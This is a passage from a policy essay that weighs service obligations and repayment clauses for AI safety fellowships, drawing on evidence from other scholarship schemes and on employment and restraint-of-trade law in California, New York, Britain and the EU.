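| 2,000 | 700 | 350 | 175 |

The middle row seems the most plausible, though that is a guess. On its assumptions, independent organisations would have jobs for fewer than half of the roughly 200 fellows that MATS supports each year, even if nobody from other programmes took one. MATS supplied only about a third of the people in Clay's dataset of nine fellowships. For fellows to fill 200 posts a year on the same assumptions, independent organisations would need to employ about 2,300 people.

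The number of posts depends more on how fast these organisations grow than on how large they are. If donors stopped funding growth and the organisations hired only to replace people who left, the middle row would fall from 88 posts to 25. This is roughly what happened to CyberCorps, where students who had signed up when jobs were plentiful graduated into a hiring freeze.

Kidd says employers struggle to hire, but jobs can still be scarce for new fellows. An organisation may have three unfilled posts and still reject most of the fellows who apply. An obligation would not help those fellows find work, and it would make them owe money even though they had tried to get the intended jobs. That is hard to defend as a response to people leaving for the labs.

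The students caught in the CyberCorps freeze proposed offering a scholarship only if a job would be waiting. Guaranteeing jobs in AI safety would be expensive. At FAR.AI's salaries, two years' pay for the 112 MATS fellows left over in the middle row would cost $22 million to $38 million per cohort, more than all the cash gifts MATS received for 2025. A funder could afford the guarantee for a small group, perhaps 10 or 20 fellows a year in a neglected area. An obligation would be easier to justify for that group because the funder would have supplied both the training and the job.

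A cheaper approach is to widen the list of qualifying jobs for people who have searched and failed. The US Department of Defense does this in the National Security Education Program, which funds the study of foreign languages and regions. Recipients first look for a federal job. If they make a good-faith effort and find none, they can meet their obligation by working in education, in a position related to what they studied. An AI safety version might start with independent organisations and then accept lab safety teams after, say, six months of unsuccessful applications. But a fellow who wanted a lab job all along could apply half-heartedly elsewhere for six months, and the funder would find that hard to prove.

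Another option is to count research done without an employer. A rule based on payroll would exclude the early MATS alumni who did alignment research on their own, even though they were independent enough of the labs to satisfy any donor. Counting independent researchers would ease the shortage, but someone would have to check that they were producing research.

### Who would decide what counts

When jobs are scarce, funders tend to broaden what qualifies, and the definition soon includes lab safety teams. CyberCorps drifted towards a broader definition. It was meant mainly to staff federal agencies, but its approved list also includes state and tribal governments, certain nonprofits that run critical infrastructure, and cybersecurity teaching posts at participating universities. About a quarter of placements have been in a category that combines state and local governments, research centres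 such as those run by the MITRE Corporation, and other approved bodies. These employers gave scholars more options, and many of them do work that the government needs, but counting more jobs also makes a high placement rate easier to achieve.

If AI safety funders did the same and counted jobs on lab safety teams as qualifying, the obligation would lose most of its effect. If a tenth of fellows go into capabilities work, a cohort of 200 would include only about 20 people whom the clause was meant to stop. The other 180 would sign a contract and file a form each year, mainly to show that they were not among the 20. If funders excluded lab teams, the obligation would affect many more careers, but those fellows would need independent jobs that may not exist.

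A list of approved employers can also allow work the program didn't intend and treat fellows unequally. A CyberCorps student told CyberScoop that several peers on internships and work placements had been moved to immigration work, which they had not signed up for, while still at approved agencies. A government AI institute would be on almost any list of approved employers, yet a new administration could redirect its staff from testing dangerous models to promoting the national AI industry. Many government posts are also closed to foreign citizens, so foreign fellows could have fewer ways to avoid the debt.

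Startups are even harder to classify. A fellow might found a company that sells tools for testing AI models, which most funders would welcome, and find two years later that its main customers are labs using the tools to build better products. If the funder had approved the company at the start, it could not fairly demand repayment just because the business later changed. If it instead reviewed the company every year, founders would have to raise money from investors without knowing whether they would personally owe the funder money after the next review.

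Each of the obvious candidates to judge which jobs count has a conflict of interest. MATS depends on lab mentors and benefits from good placement figures, so it has reasons to approve lab jobs. Coefficient Giving funds many of the independent organisations, and might more readily approve work it already supports than work by its critics. Labs would have an interest in approving their own staff's jobs. A panel drawn from universities, nonprofits and former lab staff would be more credible, but it would still have to decide which research makes AI safer, and the field has never agreed on that.

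The panel's workload would be manageable. With 200 fellows a year and two years of service each, about 400 people would be under an obligation at any time. If one case in ten needed close attention and each took five hours, the panel would spend 200 hours a year on them. Disputes would be a bigger problem than the hours, because every rejection would amount to a public ruling that a named employer's work did not count as safety.

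A funder could reduce the disputes by deciding more questions in advance. It could publish its list before applications opened, promise each cohort that it might add to the list but would not remove anything, and answer within two weeks when a fellow asked about a particular offer. CyberCorps scholars already get a ruling from OPM on each job offer, and Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025) describes that ruling as a condition of meeting the 18-month deadline. An advance ruling would also have to cover later transfers within the same company, because a fellow hired onto a lab's alignment team could move to pretraining six months later without changing employer. The funder would learn of the move only if the fellow or the lab reported it.

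## How obligations change who applies

A service obligation can change who applies to a fellowship, because some people would look for a fellowship without one. It may only reduce the number of applicants, which matters little if enough good ones remain. It may favour committed people, who give up little by promising to do work they already planned to do. It may also deter people with the best outside offers, who would give up the most and need the fellowship least.

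An obligation can deter uncommitted applicants or applicants with other good offers. Either effect makes retention look better and can lower the cohort's average ability. Suppose a programme fills 40 of its 100 places with top researchers, who each produce 10 units of useful work a year, and 60 with solid researchers, who each produce five. Half of the top researchers and a tenth of the solid ones later leave the work that donors meant to fund. The funder then adds an obligation that deters 20 of the top researchers. Solid researchers take their places, and the obligation changes nobody's decision after the training.

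| Who applies | Average ability | Share doing the intended work | Units of intended work a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone (no obligation) | 7 | 74% | 470 |
| 20 top researchers don't, half of whom would have left | 6 | 82% | 460 |
| 20 top researchers don't, all of whom would have left | 6 | 92% | 560 |

A funder that looked only at retention would count both obligations as successes, although one slightly reduces the work donors get. The outcome depends on whether an obligation deters people because of their plans or because of their other offers. Selection seems to have mattered little among the truck drivers, but they had no offers comparable to a lab's.

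### A lottery at New York University's law school

The best evidence on how the terms of an obligation affect enrolment comes from an experiment with law students. Field (2006), in *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice*, studied 270 students in New York University's classes of 1998 to 2001 who had entered a lottery for a new kind of scholarship. Winners received a grant covering two-thirds of their tuition and signed a binding contract to do public interest law, meaning low-paid legal work for governments or nonprofits. If they spent part of their first ten years in other jobs, a proportionate share of the grant became a loan. Losers borrowed the money instead, and the law school made their loan payments for up to ten years while they did public interest work.

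Field illustrates the two packages with tuition of $15,000 a year. After three years, a loser owes $45,000 and a winner owes $15,000. If they go into public interest law, the school covers the debt, so neither pays any tuition. If they join a commercial firm, the winner's $30,000 grant becomes a loan and both owe $45,000. The loans carried no interest during law school, so the packages were worth the same, and someone who cared only about money would have had no reason to prefer either.

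The enrolment figures cover all the admitted students who entered the lottery for a three-year grant, about 600 people.

| Class | Winners who enrolled | Losers who enrolled | When students learned the result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1998 | 38.5% | 37.9% | Before enrolling |
| 1999 | 42.3% | 31.5% | Before enrolling |
| 2000 | 43.5% | 23.3% | Before enrolling |
| 2001 | 35.6% | 35.5% | After enrolling |
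| All | 39.6% | 32.3% | |

The overall difference was significant only at the 10% level. According to the abstract of the journal version, Field (2009), winners were twice as likely to enrol when they knew the result beforehand, but that figure describes only the class of 2000. Students in the class of 1998 also knew, and it made no difference to them. Field's explanation is that they first heard of the scholarship in their admission letters, so nobody had applied to the school because of it. In the next two years, some people probably applied in the hope of winning and went elsewhere when they lost.

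Some evidence suggests that the grant attracted more committed students. Among those who enrolled in the classes of 1999 and 2000, losers planned to spend an average of 1.2 years of their first ten in private law firms, compared with about half a year for winners. Winners were also twice as likely to start out as judges' clerks (41% against 20%). Clerkships are competitive, so Field infers that the grant drew strong students. But winners had about the same admission test scores and college grades as losers, so the evidence that they were more able is thin.

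The grant also affected careers. Two years after graduation, 61.3% of winners were in public interest law, compared with 45.1% of losers. In the classes of 1998 and 2001, where the lottery had not changed who enrolled, the figures for people who had entered for the three-year grant were 68.6% and 47.4%. That gap of 21 percentage points is based on 35 winners and 79 losers and has a margin of error of about 19 points. The true effect may be larger than these estimates, because 48 of the people Field counted as losers won a grant in a later lottery.

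Field attributes the difference to debt aversion, a dislike of owing money that goes beyond what the debt costs. In her model, students try to maximise

U = Σ δᵗ[u(cₜ) − v(dₜ) + θpₜ]

Here c is a person's spending in year t, and u is the satisfaction it brings. Their debt is d, and v is the distress it causes. The term p equals one in years of public interest work and zero otherwise, θ is how much the person values that work, and δ gives later years less weight. The two packages are equally attractive unless debt causes distress, and even then they differ only for graduates who do public interest work. Those graduates have no tuition debt under the grant, but carry a slowly shrinking loan under the repayment scheme. The grant therefore makes public interest work more attractive without making firm work less so. Field estimates that each extra $10,000 of law school debt reduced the chance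 of being in public interest law two years after graduation by about six percentage points.

Field also found little sign that winning a "Public Service Scholarship" strengthened students' sense of purpose or impressed employers. Winners and losers took public interest summer jobs at similar rates, and the importance they gave to social contribution changed by similar amounts during law school. Winners earned about 10% more in public interest jobs, but the difference disappeared once Field adjusted for clerkships and grades. Field also thinks it unlikely that losers feared the school would stop paying their loans during the ten years, because the repayment scheme was old and well established. An AI safety fellow would have more reason to doubt a donor's promise of payments years ahead.

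The experiment compares two forms of obligation. It can't show how either compares with unconditional support, because both groups received help only if they did public interest work. All the students had volunteered, so it also provides no evidence about people who would refuse any condition. And the sums were large relative to a lawyer's salary. The three-year grant was worth about $36,000, more than the average starting salary in public interest law in 1998 and over a third of the average in private practice. By comparison, the $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing that MATS offers for summer 2027 total about an eighth of a $350,000 lab salary.

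Field's results are still useful for choosing between a convertible grant and payment after service. They suggest that if trainees would otherwise have to borrow, the funder should pay before service. A programme that withheld the stipend until fellows had served would make some of them live on loans or savings for three months, which is close to the package that worked less well at NYU. NYU did not test a bonus on top of the usual stipend, which would leave the fellow with no debt in any job. Under a convertible grant, fellows who hate debt would probably be more reluctant to leave than the amount alone would make them, since leaving would create the debt, but they would also be more reluctant to sign. A convertible grant may therefore be better than a bonus at keeping people who accept it, but worse at attracting them.

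### Who accepts a binding offer

People who refuse an obligation don't appear in a programme's placement figures. Researchers can learn about them through a stated-choice study, which uses people's answers to hypothetical offers to work out what they would trade for what. Goto and Kakihara (2016), in *A discrete choice experiment studying students' preferences for scholarships*, presented eight such offers from private medical schools to Japanese students preparing for entrance exams, and 347 gave complete answers. The offers varied in tuition and location, and some required five, seven or nine years of service in a rural region, a fixed specialty or both.

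Longer obligations deterred the Japanese students. By the study's estimates, one more year of service had about the same effect as an extra $2,000 a year in tuition. An obligation to enter a fixed specialty also deterred them, but an obligation to work in a rural region did not. The rural result is unusual, since the review *Preferences of health professions learners* found an aversion to rural jobs in 14 of 15 studies, though people born in rural areas minded less. If AI safety applicants resemble the Japanese students, a clause that fixed their research topic might deter more of them than one that only ruled out certain employers.

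Students with more options were much less willing to accept a service obligation. Goto and Kakihara separated students willing to consider expensive private schools from those who planned to apply only to cheap public ones, and estimated how many in each group would accept free tuition in return for nine years in a fixed specialty in a rural region. They estimated that 78% of the public-only group would accept, compared with 36% of those considering private schools. The estimates also imply that offsetting an extra year of service would take a cut of about $4,600 in annual tuition for students considering private schools, and about $1,450 for the others. The study probably understates how much outside offers matter, because students had to imagine that only one private school had accepted them. A strong AI safety applicant may have several offers.

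In China, people with fewer options seem to take the places that carry an obligation. *Evaluation of a medical education policy with compulsory rural service in China* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,041 graduating medical students who had received free tuition in return for six years at a rural health centre. Nearly 18% gave a low exam score as their main reason for choosing the programme. *The relationship between alexithymia, empathy, willingness to fulfill the contract* reports a separate survey of 495 such students, of whom only 21.4% had reached the score for the ordinary clinical course. The contract may not explain the whole gap, because the work itself may attract weaker students. *Student selection cannot resolve the lack of general practitioners and country doctors* (Hissbach, Zimmermann and Hampe, 2017) discusses a Munich survey that linked lower school grades to an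 interest in rural or general practice.

The Chinese students did not seem especially committed either. Only 1.9% said they were willing to work at a rural health centre, yet 86.1% went to work at one. Between 23% and 30% did not know basic terms of the contract, such as the length of service or the penalty for leaving. Graduates who broke the contract had to repay their tuition and a fine, and faced restrictions on practising medicine in the province. Penalties that strong can fill posts with people who don't want them. That may be good enough for a clinic with no doctor, but a reluctant researcher could hold a qualifying job for two years and produce very little.

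German students who accept an obligation look more willing. Bavaria reserves some medical school places for people who agree to work as family doctors in an underserved area for at least ten years, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for breaking the contract. Krauthausen, Wingender and colleagues (2026), in *Rural admission quota in Germany*, asked 158 of these students to rate statements from one to five. The average rating was 3.96 for being interested in general practice even without the contract, and 3.90 for being unable to study medicine without the quota. Asked which specialty they would choose if they were free, about a quarter of the students chose general practice and half were undecided. The agency that runs the quota invited the students to take part, and only 37% replied, so the true level of commitment may be lower.

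How a programme recruits can matter even when everyone owes service. Medical graduates in Thailand must do three years of rural service or pay a penalty. In 2012, 90% of graduates recruited through a special track intended to serve, compared with 74% of those from the normal track, according to *Thailand special recruitment track of medical students*. An AI safety funder might therefore gain as much by recruiting people who already want independent work as by making every fellow sign a contract.

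### Family wealth and nationality

People who need the money are more likely to accept an obligation. The Chinese students had household incomes 23% lower than classmates without a contract. In Bavaria, 72% of quota students received money from parents or relatives, compared with 85% of other students, and the quota students were more likely to work during term. Some of the other students thought the quota was unfair because a rich family could pay the penalty. Goto and Kakihara warn that poorer students could similarly end up in rural areas and unpopular specialties while richer ones choose freely.

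An AI safety programme could create the same divide by accident. In the 2024 alumni survey by MATS, 30% said they would have come without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and 72% described mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. A programme might therefore offer some places with a stipend and an obligation, and others with neither. That would keep some strong candidates who object to the clause, but those who could afford to refuse the stipend would mostly be people with savings or family support. Everyone else would have to accept the obligation.

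Whether people would give up a stipend is also a poor guide to whether they would accept an obligation. Someone might forgo $15,000 to spend three months with a good mentor but still refuse to rule out a lab job for two years. The survey also left out anyone who had turned down a place.

Nationality also affects outside options. Anthropic required fellows in its cohorts starting in May and July 2026 to have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and did not sponsor visas. MATS covers the cost of a J-1 visa, which lets foreign trainees come to the United States. An applicant from India or Brazil without a work permit might therefore accept an obligation at MATS that an American with the same skills would avoid by going to Anthropic. The Indian or Brazilian fellow would then find it harder to get a qualifying job, both in government and at any nonprofit too small to sponsor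 a visa. The clause would therefore tend to attract the applicants at greatest risk of ending up in debt despite trying to meet the obligation.

### Whether a deep pool makes a condition cheap

MATS had about 18 applicants for each of its 120 places in summer 2026, so it could lose half its applicants and still have nine for each place. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of the applicants had applied before. People who apply again are keen, and might well accept an obligation.

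Far fewer candidates remain at the end of the selection process. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants, of whom mentors ranked only 189 as people they might take. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. If a clause had put off more than a third of the ranked candidates, too few would have remained for MATS to make 126 offers. However, mentors may have stopped ranking once they had enough names. They had invited 519 people to an interview or a test task, and some of those they didn't rank may have been almost as good.

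The reserve also varies by subject. Applicants could choose more than one track, so the rows overlap.

| Track | Applied | Ranked by a mentor | Offered a place | Ranked per offer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 147 | 107 | 1.4 |
| Theory | 687 | 75 | 36 | 2.1 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 30 | 17 | 1.8 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 25 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |

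Technical governance had only five more ranked applicants than offers. A donor who wants researchers to work for governments and independent institutes might well attach an obligation to these places first, but MATS would have few replacements for anyone who refused.

Earlier cohorts suggest that the number of applicants matters less than who they are. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports between 878 and 1,454 completed applications in each of the four cohorts before summer 2026. Mentors' average rating of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten. The ratings give no sign that a smaller pool produced weaker fellows, although mentors may judge fellows relative to others in their cohort.

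If a clause drove away the best applicants in particular, MATS would struggle to find equally good replacements. Its own review of selection, MATS (2026), found that application information explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on one coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. The review concluded that the quality of the applicant pool limits the quality of a cohort more than the selection method does. MATS would also find it hard to exempt the applicants who will do best from the clause, because it can't reliably tell who they are.

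The loss from deterring strong applicants depends on how unequal researchers are. Suppose that in a cohort of 120 fellows, six produce ten units of work each and the rest produce one each, for a total of 174. If a clause drives away three of the six and ordinary fellows replace them, the cohort loses 27 units, or about 16%. If the clause also keeps six ordinary fellows out of capabilities work, it recovers only six units. If all the fellows were equally productive, replacing three of them would lose nothing, and the clause would still gain the six units.

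AI safety is probably closer to the unequal case. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have co-founded an AI safety startup that is still active. A startup doesn't necessarily do good, but a successful founder creates jobs for other researchers. Founders also have more reason than most to avoid an obligation, because startups are hard to classify.

The strongest candidates can also go straight to a fellowship run by a lab. Anthropic's fellowship pays $46,200 over 12 weeks, while MATS pays $19,200 plus housing and food, and Anthropic's advertised terms include no service obligation. In early 2026, Anthropic said that more than 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. A clause meant to keep researchers independent could therefore lead some of the best ones to join a lab sooner.

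A donor who wants independent researchers loses little when someone who was certain to join a lab takes a fellowship at Anthropic instead of MATS, because that frees a place for somebody else. The donor loses more when the clause deters an undecided applicant who might have chosen independent work after three months with a good mentor but won't promise to do so beforehand. Labs have a limited number of fellowship places, so only the most able undecided applicants could avoid the clause this way.

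Nobody appears to have asked AI safety applicants how they would respond to an obligation. MATS could find out cheaply by showing each applicant several hypothetical offers, as Goto and Kakihara did, and promising not to show the answers to mentors. It could then compare the answers of applicants whom mentors ranked with those of the rest. If the ranked applicants objected no more than the others, there would be enough strong candidates for a funder to try a clause on a small group. If they objected much more, a clause could drive away the applicants mentors want, and the 2,000 other applications would do little to make up for the loss.

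## Whether a private funder could enforce repayment

If a fellow signs a repayment clause, joins a frontier lab and doesn't pay, a charity must sue for breach of contract, persuade a court that the clause is lawful, and then collect the money itself. A government can often collect such a debt without going to court. US federal agencies can intercept a debtor's tax refund and order an employer to withhold up to 15% of the person's pay, and Congress has written into law a tripled penalty for National Health Service Corps scholars who break their service commitment.

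Suing can cost more than the debt. California lets organisations use its small claims courts only for sums up to $6,250, less than a third of the $20,250 bill in the earlier example, so the funder would need a lawyer. Midpage's case summary *USS-POSCO Industries v. Floyd* (2016) describes a California company that sued a former trainee, Floyd Case, for $28,000 in training costs. Case countersued, and the company won and asked for about $160,000 in legal fees. The trial court awarded half, but an appeals court reversed the award and said the company could recover fees only if Case had brought his claims in bad faith. Most fellows would probably settle much sooner, but a charity known for never suing would collect only from people who chose to pay.

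Bankruptcy law gives charities one advantage, because it usually doesn't cancel an educational loan from a programme that a nonprofit institution funds, unless repaying it would cause undue hardship. It is unclear whether a 12-week research fellowship counts as education for this purpose, and few people on a lab salary would go bankrupt over $20,250 anyway.

### Compensation or punishment

No court would order the fellow to work for a nonprofit. California's Civil Code rules out orders that compel personal service, and courts elsewhere in the United States and in Britain follow the same principle. A funder could therefore enforce a service obligation only through the payment the fellow owes for breaking it.

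Courts also limit the size of that payment. They generally enforce a sum fixed in advance if it was a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if its purpose is to punish. A federal court in Texas applied this distinction to training in *National Training Fund for the Sheet Metal & Air Conditioning Industry v. Maddux* (1990). Funds supported by employers in the industry had paid for Zane Maddux to train as a sheet metal worker. He had agreed to work for a contributing employer or repay the cost in cash, then joined a company that didn't contribute. The court ordered him to pay, but said workers can owe reimbursement "only up to the line of recompense".

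On that reasoning, an AI safety funder could probably defend the $27,000 that MATS spends on a summer fellow's stipend and computing, reduced for each month served. It could perhaps defend Kidd's figure of $40,800 for an additional fellow if it kept good accounts. The average of about $100,000 in gifts per fellow would be much harder to justify, because some of that money pays for growth. A tripled bill would almost certainly look like a penalty, which Congress can impose by statute but a charity can't impose by contract.

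The funder would also have to explain what it had lost. The Texas court stressed that the sheet metal funds were "not charities, giving away their resources", and trained people to benefit their members. A donor to MATS is giving money away, and when a researcher leaves safety work, the loss falls on the public rather than the donor. A claim for the money the fellow received is therefore safer than one for the value of the lost research.

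Another apprenticeship case is closer to the problem of trainees leaving for labs. In the Seventh Circuit's *Milwaukee Area Joint Apprenticeship Training Committee for Elec. Industry v. Howell* (1995), electrical employers paid 1% of their payroll into a training fund. Newly trained electricians were leaving for employers that didn't contribute, so the fund began to treat training as a loan. Apprentices could leave the industry without repaying, or work off the debt at any employer that contributed to this fund or a similar one. Andrew Howell borrowed $10,206.92, then took a job with the City of Milwaukee. The city paid to train its own apprentices, but not through a trust fund, and the court held that he had broken the agreement. The fund won the appeal, which was mainly about whether its trustees had breached their duties under federal benefits law.

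AI safety funders could copy this design by cancelling a fellow's debt if the lab that hired them helped pay for outside training. This would give the lab a reason to contribute. But Anthropic might argue that its own fellowship, unlike Milwaukee's training programme, was a sufficient contribution, so the contract would have to define precisely what counts as one.

A convertible grant avoids some of the argument over penalties, but lending law may apply to it. In 2021 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau acted against Better Future Forward, a nonprofit whose students repaid their support with a share of their income. The bureau treated the repayment agreements as private education loans and faulted the nonprofit for not making the disclosures required for such loans.

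### California's ban on stay-or-pay clauses

Even a fair repayment sum can't be enforced if the clause itself is illegal. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025), or AB 692, restricts repayment terms in contracts made from 1 January 2026. Its supporters were mainly worried about employers that charge people for leaving. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 692 (Kalra)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, describes a nurse who quit 13 months into a two-year hospital contract and then received seven letters from a collection agency demanding $2,000 for her training.

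AB 692 covers far more than hospitals. "Worker" includes anyone taking part in a job training or skills training programme, and "training provider" covers any organisation that runs one, "whether or not affiliated with an employer". Fellows in Berkeley and MATS seem to fit these definitions. The law bans contract terms that make a worker pay an employer, training provider or debt collector if the worker's job or work relationship with "a specific employer" ends. It also bans terms that start or resume collection of a debt at that point. Calling the support a loan and suspending repayment while the fellow served would not avoid the ban.

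A charity's best defence is that the ban applies only to employment contracts and to contracts that someone must sign "as a condition of employment or a work relationship", and that fellows sign as a condition of training. A fellow could reply that legislators would hardly have mentioned trainees and unaffiliated training providers if they meant to exempt fellowship contracts. The charity might answer that the definitions mention them to catch employers that send recruits to outside trainers. It could add that the earlier draft listed interns, apprentices and independent contractors as workers, and that legislators removed this list, though they kept the wording about training programmes.

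No court appears to have decided this question or applied AB 692 to a charity's fellowship. The conclusions below about particular clauses are therefore inferences from the law's text, except where a court's ruling supports them.

The riskiest clause would require a fellow to stay at a named nonprofit for two years or repay the cost of training. The debt would arise when the fellow's job with a specific employer ended, which is what AB 692 describes. The clause would almost certainly be unlawful if the nonprofit made new staff sign it. If the fellow signed it with MATS months before finding a job, the charity could still argue that it was a condition of training.

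A list of 30 approved employers would be somewhat safer, because a fellow could leave one for another without owing anything. But a fellow who left an approved employer for a lab would still owe money on leaving, and a court might see little difference. The risk would also grow as the list shrank, and a fellow working on an unusual topic might have only one realistic employer on it.

The law's exemptions would not help much. It exempts government programmes for loan repayment or forgiveness, state-approved apprenticeships, the cost of a degree from an accredited institution, and mortgages and other home finance. A MATS fellowship is none of these. Even the contract that Floyd Case signed would probably be illegal today. *Drafting Repayment Agreements Under California's AB 692*, a guide for employers from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists employer-created training among the kinds whose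 cost employers generally can't recover.

A further exemption covers bonuses paid at the start of a job. An independent nonprofit that hired a former fellow could pay them $27,000 on their first day, perhaps with a donor's money, and require them to repay a proportionate share if they resigned within two years. The terms would have to be in a separate agreement, charge no interest, and give the fellow at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The fellow would also need the option of receiving the bonus after two years instead, with no risk of repayment. This would recover the unearned part of the bonus, but not the cost of the fellowship.

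Anyone who breaks the law owes actual damages or $5,000 per worker, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, and a worker can sue on behalf of others in the same position. If a cohort of 120 fellows had all signed an unlawful clause, the funder would owe at least $600,000, even if it had never tried to collect from any of them.

### A charge for joining a lab

AB 692 seems less of an obstacle to a clause that makes fellows repay if they join a frontier lab, because the debt would arise from starting the lab job rather than from leaving another job. A fellow who left a nonprofit for a university would owe nothing, while one who went straight from MATS to a lab would owe the full amount. The MATS fellow might still argue that the fellowship was itself a work relationship, but its end would not create the debt.

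The obstacle to this clause would instead be a much older law, California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*, which makes a contract void to the extent that it restrains anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. A clause can break this rule without forbidding a job. In 1916 the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a $5,000 charge on a man who competed with the buyers of his shares, because having to pay would deter him from competing. *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp* extended the rule to lost benefits in 1965. Muggill had qualified for a pension, but his former employer cancelled it when he went to work for a competitor. The court held that the cancellation was void because it restrained him from lawful work.

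A funder could rely on cases in which courts let employers recover training costs. Seyfarth's *California Court Finds That Contract Provision Requiring Departing Police Officer to Reimburse* describes a 2008 case in which Oakland recovered about $8,000 for police academy training from an officer who had agreed to stay five years. Case's agreement also survived a challenge under section 16600. SHRM's *Calif. Court Upholds Employee's Agreement to Reimburse Training Costs* reports that the repayment started at $30,000 and fell by $1,000 for each month he stayed after the programme.

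But the officer and Case owed the same amount wherever they went next. A clause that charged a fellow only for joining OpenAI, Anthropic or another frontier lab would depend on the new employer, as the clause in Muggill's case did. So AB 692 now restricts the kind of clause that survived section 16600, and a clause written to avoid AB 692 looks more like the one the court struck down in Muggill's case.

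Some legal authority supports the funder. KMM (2000), a law firm's note, reports that a federal appeals court upheld an IBM agreement that required an employee to return profits from stock options if he joined a competitor within six months of exercising them. California's highest court later issued a stricter decision. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had argued that section 16600 outlawed only contracts that completely prohibited someone from working in their profession (Allen Matkins, 2008). The court disagreed, and lawmakers later wrote its decision into section 16600.

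A funder could also argue that these strict rules apply only to employment, and that a charity is not an employer trying to suppress a competitor. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court applied a more flexible test of reasonableness to restrictions between businesses. But that case involved a deal between two drug companies, which is very different from restricting a researcher's freedom to change jobs, and section 16600 protects "anyone", not just employees.

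The amount might matter too. AALRR's *Ninth Circuit Voids No Re-Hire Provision* describes a case in which a federal appeals court asked whether a legal settlement significantly or materially impeded a doctor's work. The settlement barred him from working for a large medical group. In an earlier appeal in the same case, the judges gave weight to the group's size, according to Mintz's *California Non-Compete Update* (2015). Frontier labs are few, but they employ a large share of people in the field, so a court might take the same view of a clause that named them.

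A funder could argue that $20,250 is too small, compared with a lab salary, to stop anyone from taking the job. That might persuade a court to enforce the clause, but the funder would be conceding that the clause doesn't keep researchers independent. A donor who wants fewer people to join labs would need a larger charge, which a court would be more likely to strike down.

Having fellows sign the contract in another state might not help. The Senate committee notes that a 2023 California law makes contracts that break the state's restraint-of-trade rules unenforceable regardless of where and when people signed them. A fellow who trained in London and moved to a lab in San Francisco could therefore try to use California law against the funder.

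A bonus for completing two years of independent work looks much safer. The fellow would never owe anything, so there would be no debt for AB 692 to prohibit. The exemption for signing bonuses also requires employers to offer deferred payment as the alternative to repayment, which suggests that legislators did not object to deferral. The funder should still avoid promising fellows a growing balance that it would cancel if they joined a lab. A fellow could argue that losing money credited for past months was a restraint on lawful work, as losing his pension was for Muggill. The funder could avoid that argument by paying each instalment as soon as the fellow has earned it.

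### New York's narrower law

New York's Trapped at Work Act would apply to fewer fellowships. As first signed in December 2025, it protected interns and volunteers as well as employees, and covered organisations that trained workers for an employer they were linked to. It also applied to agreements that described the payment as reimbursement for training by a third party. The New York State Assembly's *A. 9452* (2026), signed in February 2026, removed all of these provisions. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1050* (2026), the ban now applies to money an employee owes an employer, or the employer's agent or assignee, for leaving before a set date.

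Under that wording, a charity that never employed the fellow and acted only for itself could probably require repayment if the fellow left a named nonprofit. The ban could apply if the charity collected the debt on the nonprofit's behalf, or if the nonprofit made staff sign the agreement.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1052* (2026) lets employers recover the cost of a "transferable credential", which can include a certificate of course completion that employers widely recognise. This exemption is broader than California's for accredited degrees, but employers can recover only tuition, fees and required materials. MATS charges no tuition, and its largest cash payment to a fellow is a stipend, so an employer that had paid for a similar fellowship might be able to recover very little.

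Lawyers disagree about when the amended law takes effect. The amendment sets the date as "one year after it shall have become a law", where "it" could mean the original act or the amendment. Paglialonga and Piccigallo, in *New York Enacts Chapter Amendment to "Trapped at Work Act"*, and the law firm Reed Smith give the date as 19 December 2026, which is also the date in the state's online code. Lada and Param (2026), in *New York Amends Trapped at Work Act*, give 13 February 2027. Armstrong and Barsoum (2026), in *New York's "Trapped at Work Act"*, reported in August that the state's Department of Labor had not settled the question, and advised employers to prepare for the earlier date. Paglialonga and Piccigallo warn that the law may also apply to agreements signed before it takes effect, so waiting for an answer would be risky.

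Employees can't sue under the act, but they can complain to the department, which can fine an employer $1,000 to $5,000 for each violation. A charge for joining a lab would fall outside the act because it doesn't depend on leaving a specific employer early. New York's courts would probably ask whether the charge was a reasonable restriction on the fellow's work. A funder would have a better chance under that test than under section 16600, though a charity with no trade secrets or customers to protect might struggle to show a legitimate interest.

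### Britain and the European Union

British courts also refuse to enforce a restraint of trade unless it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than is reasonable. An agreement to repay training costs can pass this test. In *Strathclyde Regional Council v Neil* (1984), a Scottish court made a social worker repay part of her training costs because she left before completing the two years of work she had promised.

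A court may refuse to enforce a promise to pay someone for staying out of an industry. In *Wyatt v Kreglinger and Fernau* (1933), a retired employee received a pension on condition that he did not enter the wool trade. When the company stopped paying, he sued and lost because the court considered the arrangement an unlawful restraint of trade. A fellow who turned down a lab job for a promised bonus could likewise be unable to recover it if the donor refused to pay. The agreement should therefore reward work the fellow has done, not just staying out of labs.

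Britain's rule on penalties is slightly more favorable to a charity than the American one. Since *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), courts have asked whether a charge is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the contract performed. A funder could argue that its interest in safer AI goes beyond getting its money back. But it would find it hard to justify sending a tripled bill to someone who had received only a $15,000 stipend.

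In the European Union, the leading case comes from football. Olivier Bernard trained for three years at the French club Olympique Lyonnais. When it offered him a one-year professional contract, he refused and joined Newcastle United in England. Lyonnais demanded about €53,000, roughly what he would have earned under the contract. In 2010 the EU's top court accepted that clubs could receive compensation for training, since they would otherwise have less reason to train young players. But it ruled that the amount had to reflect the real costs of training, which a claim based on a year's salary did not.

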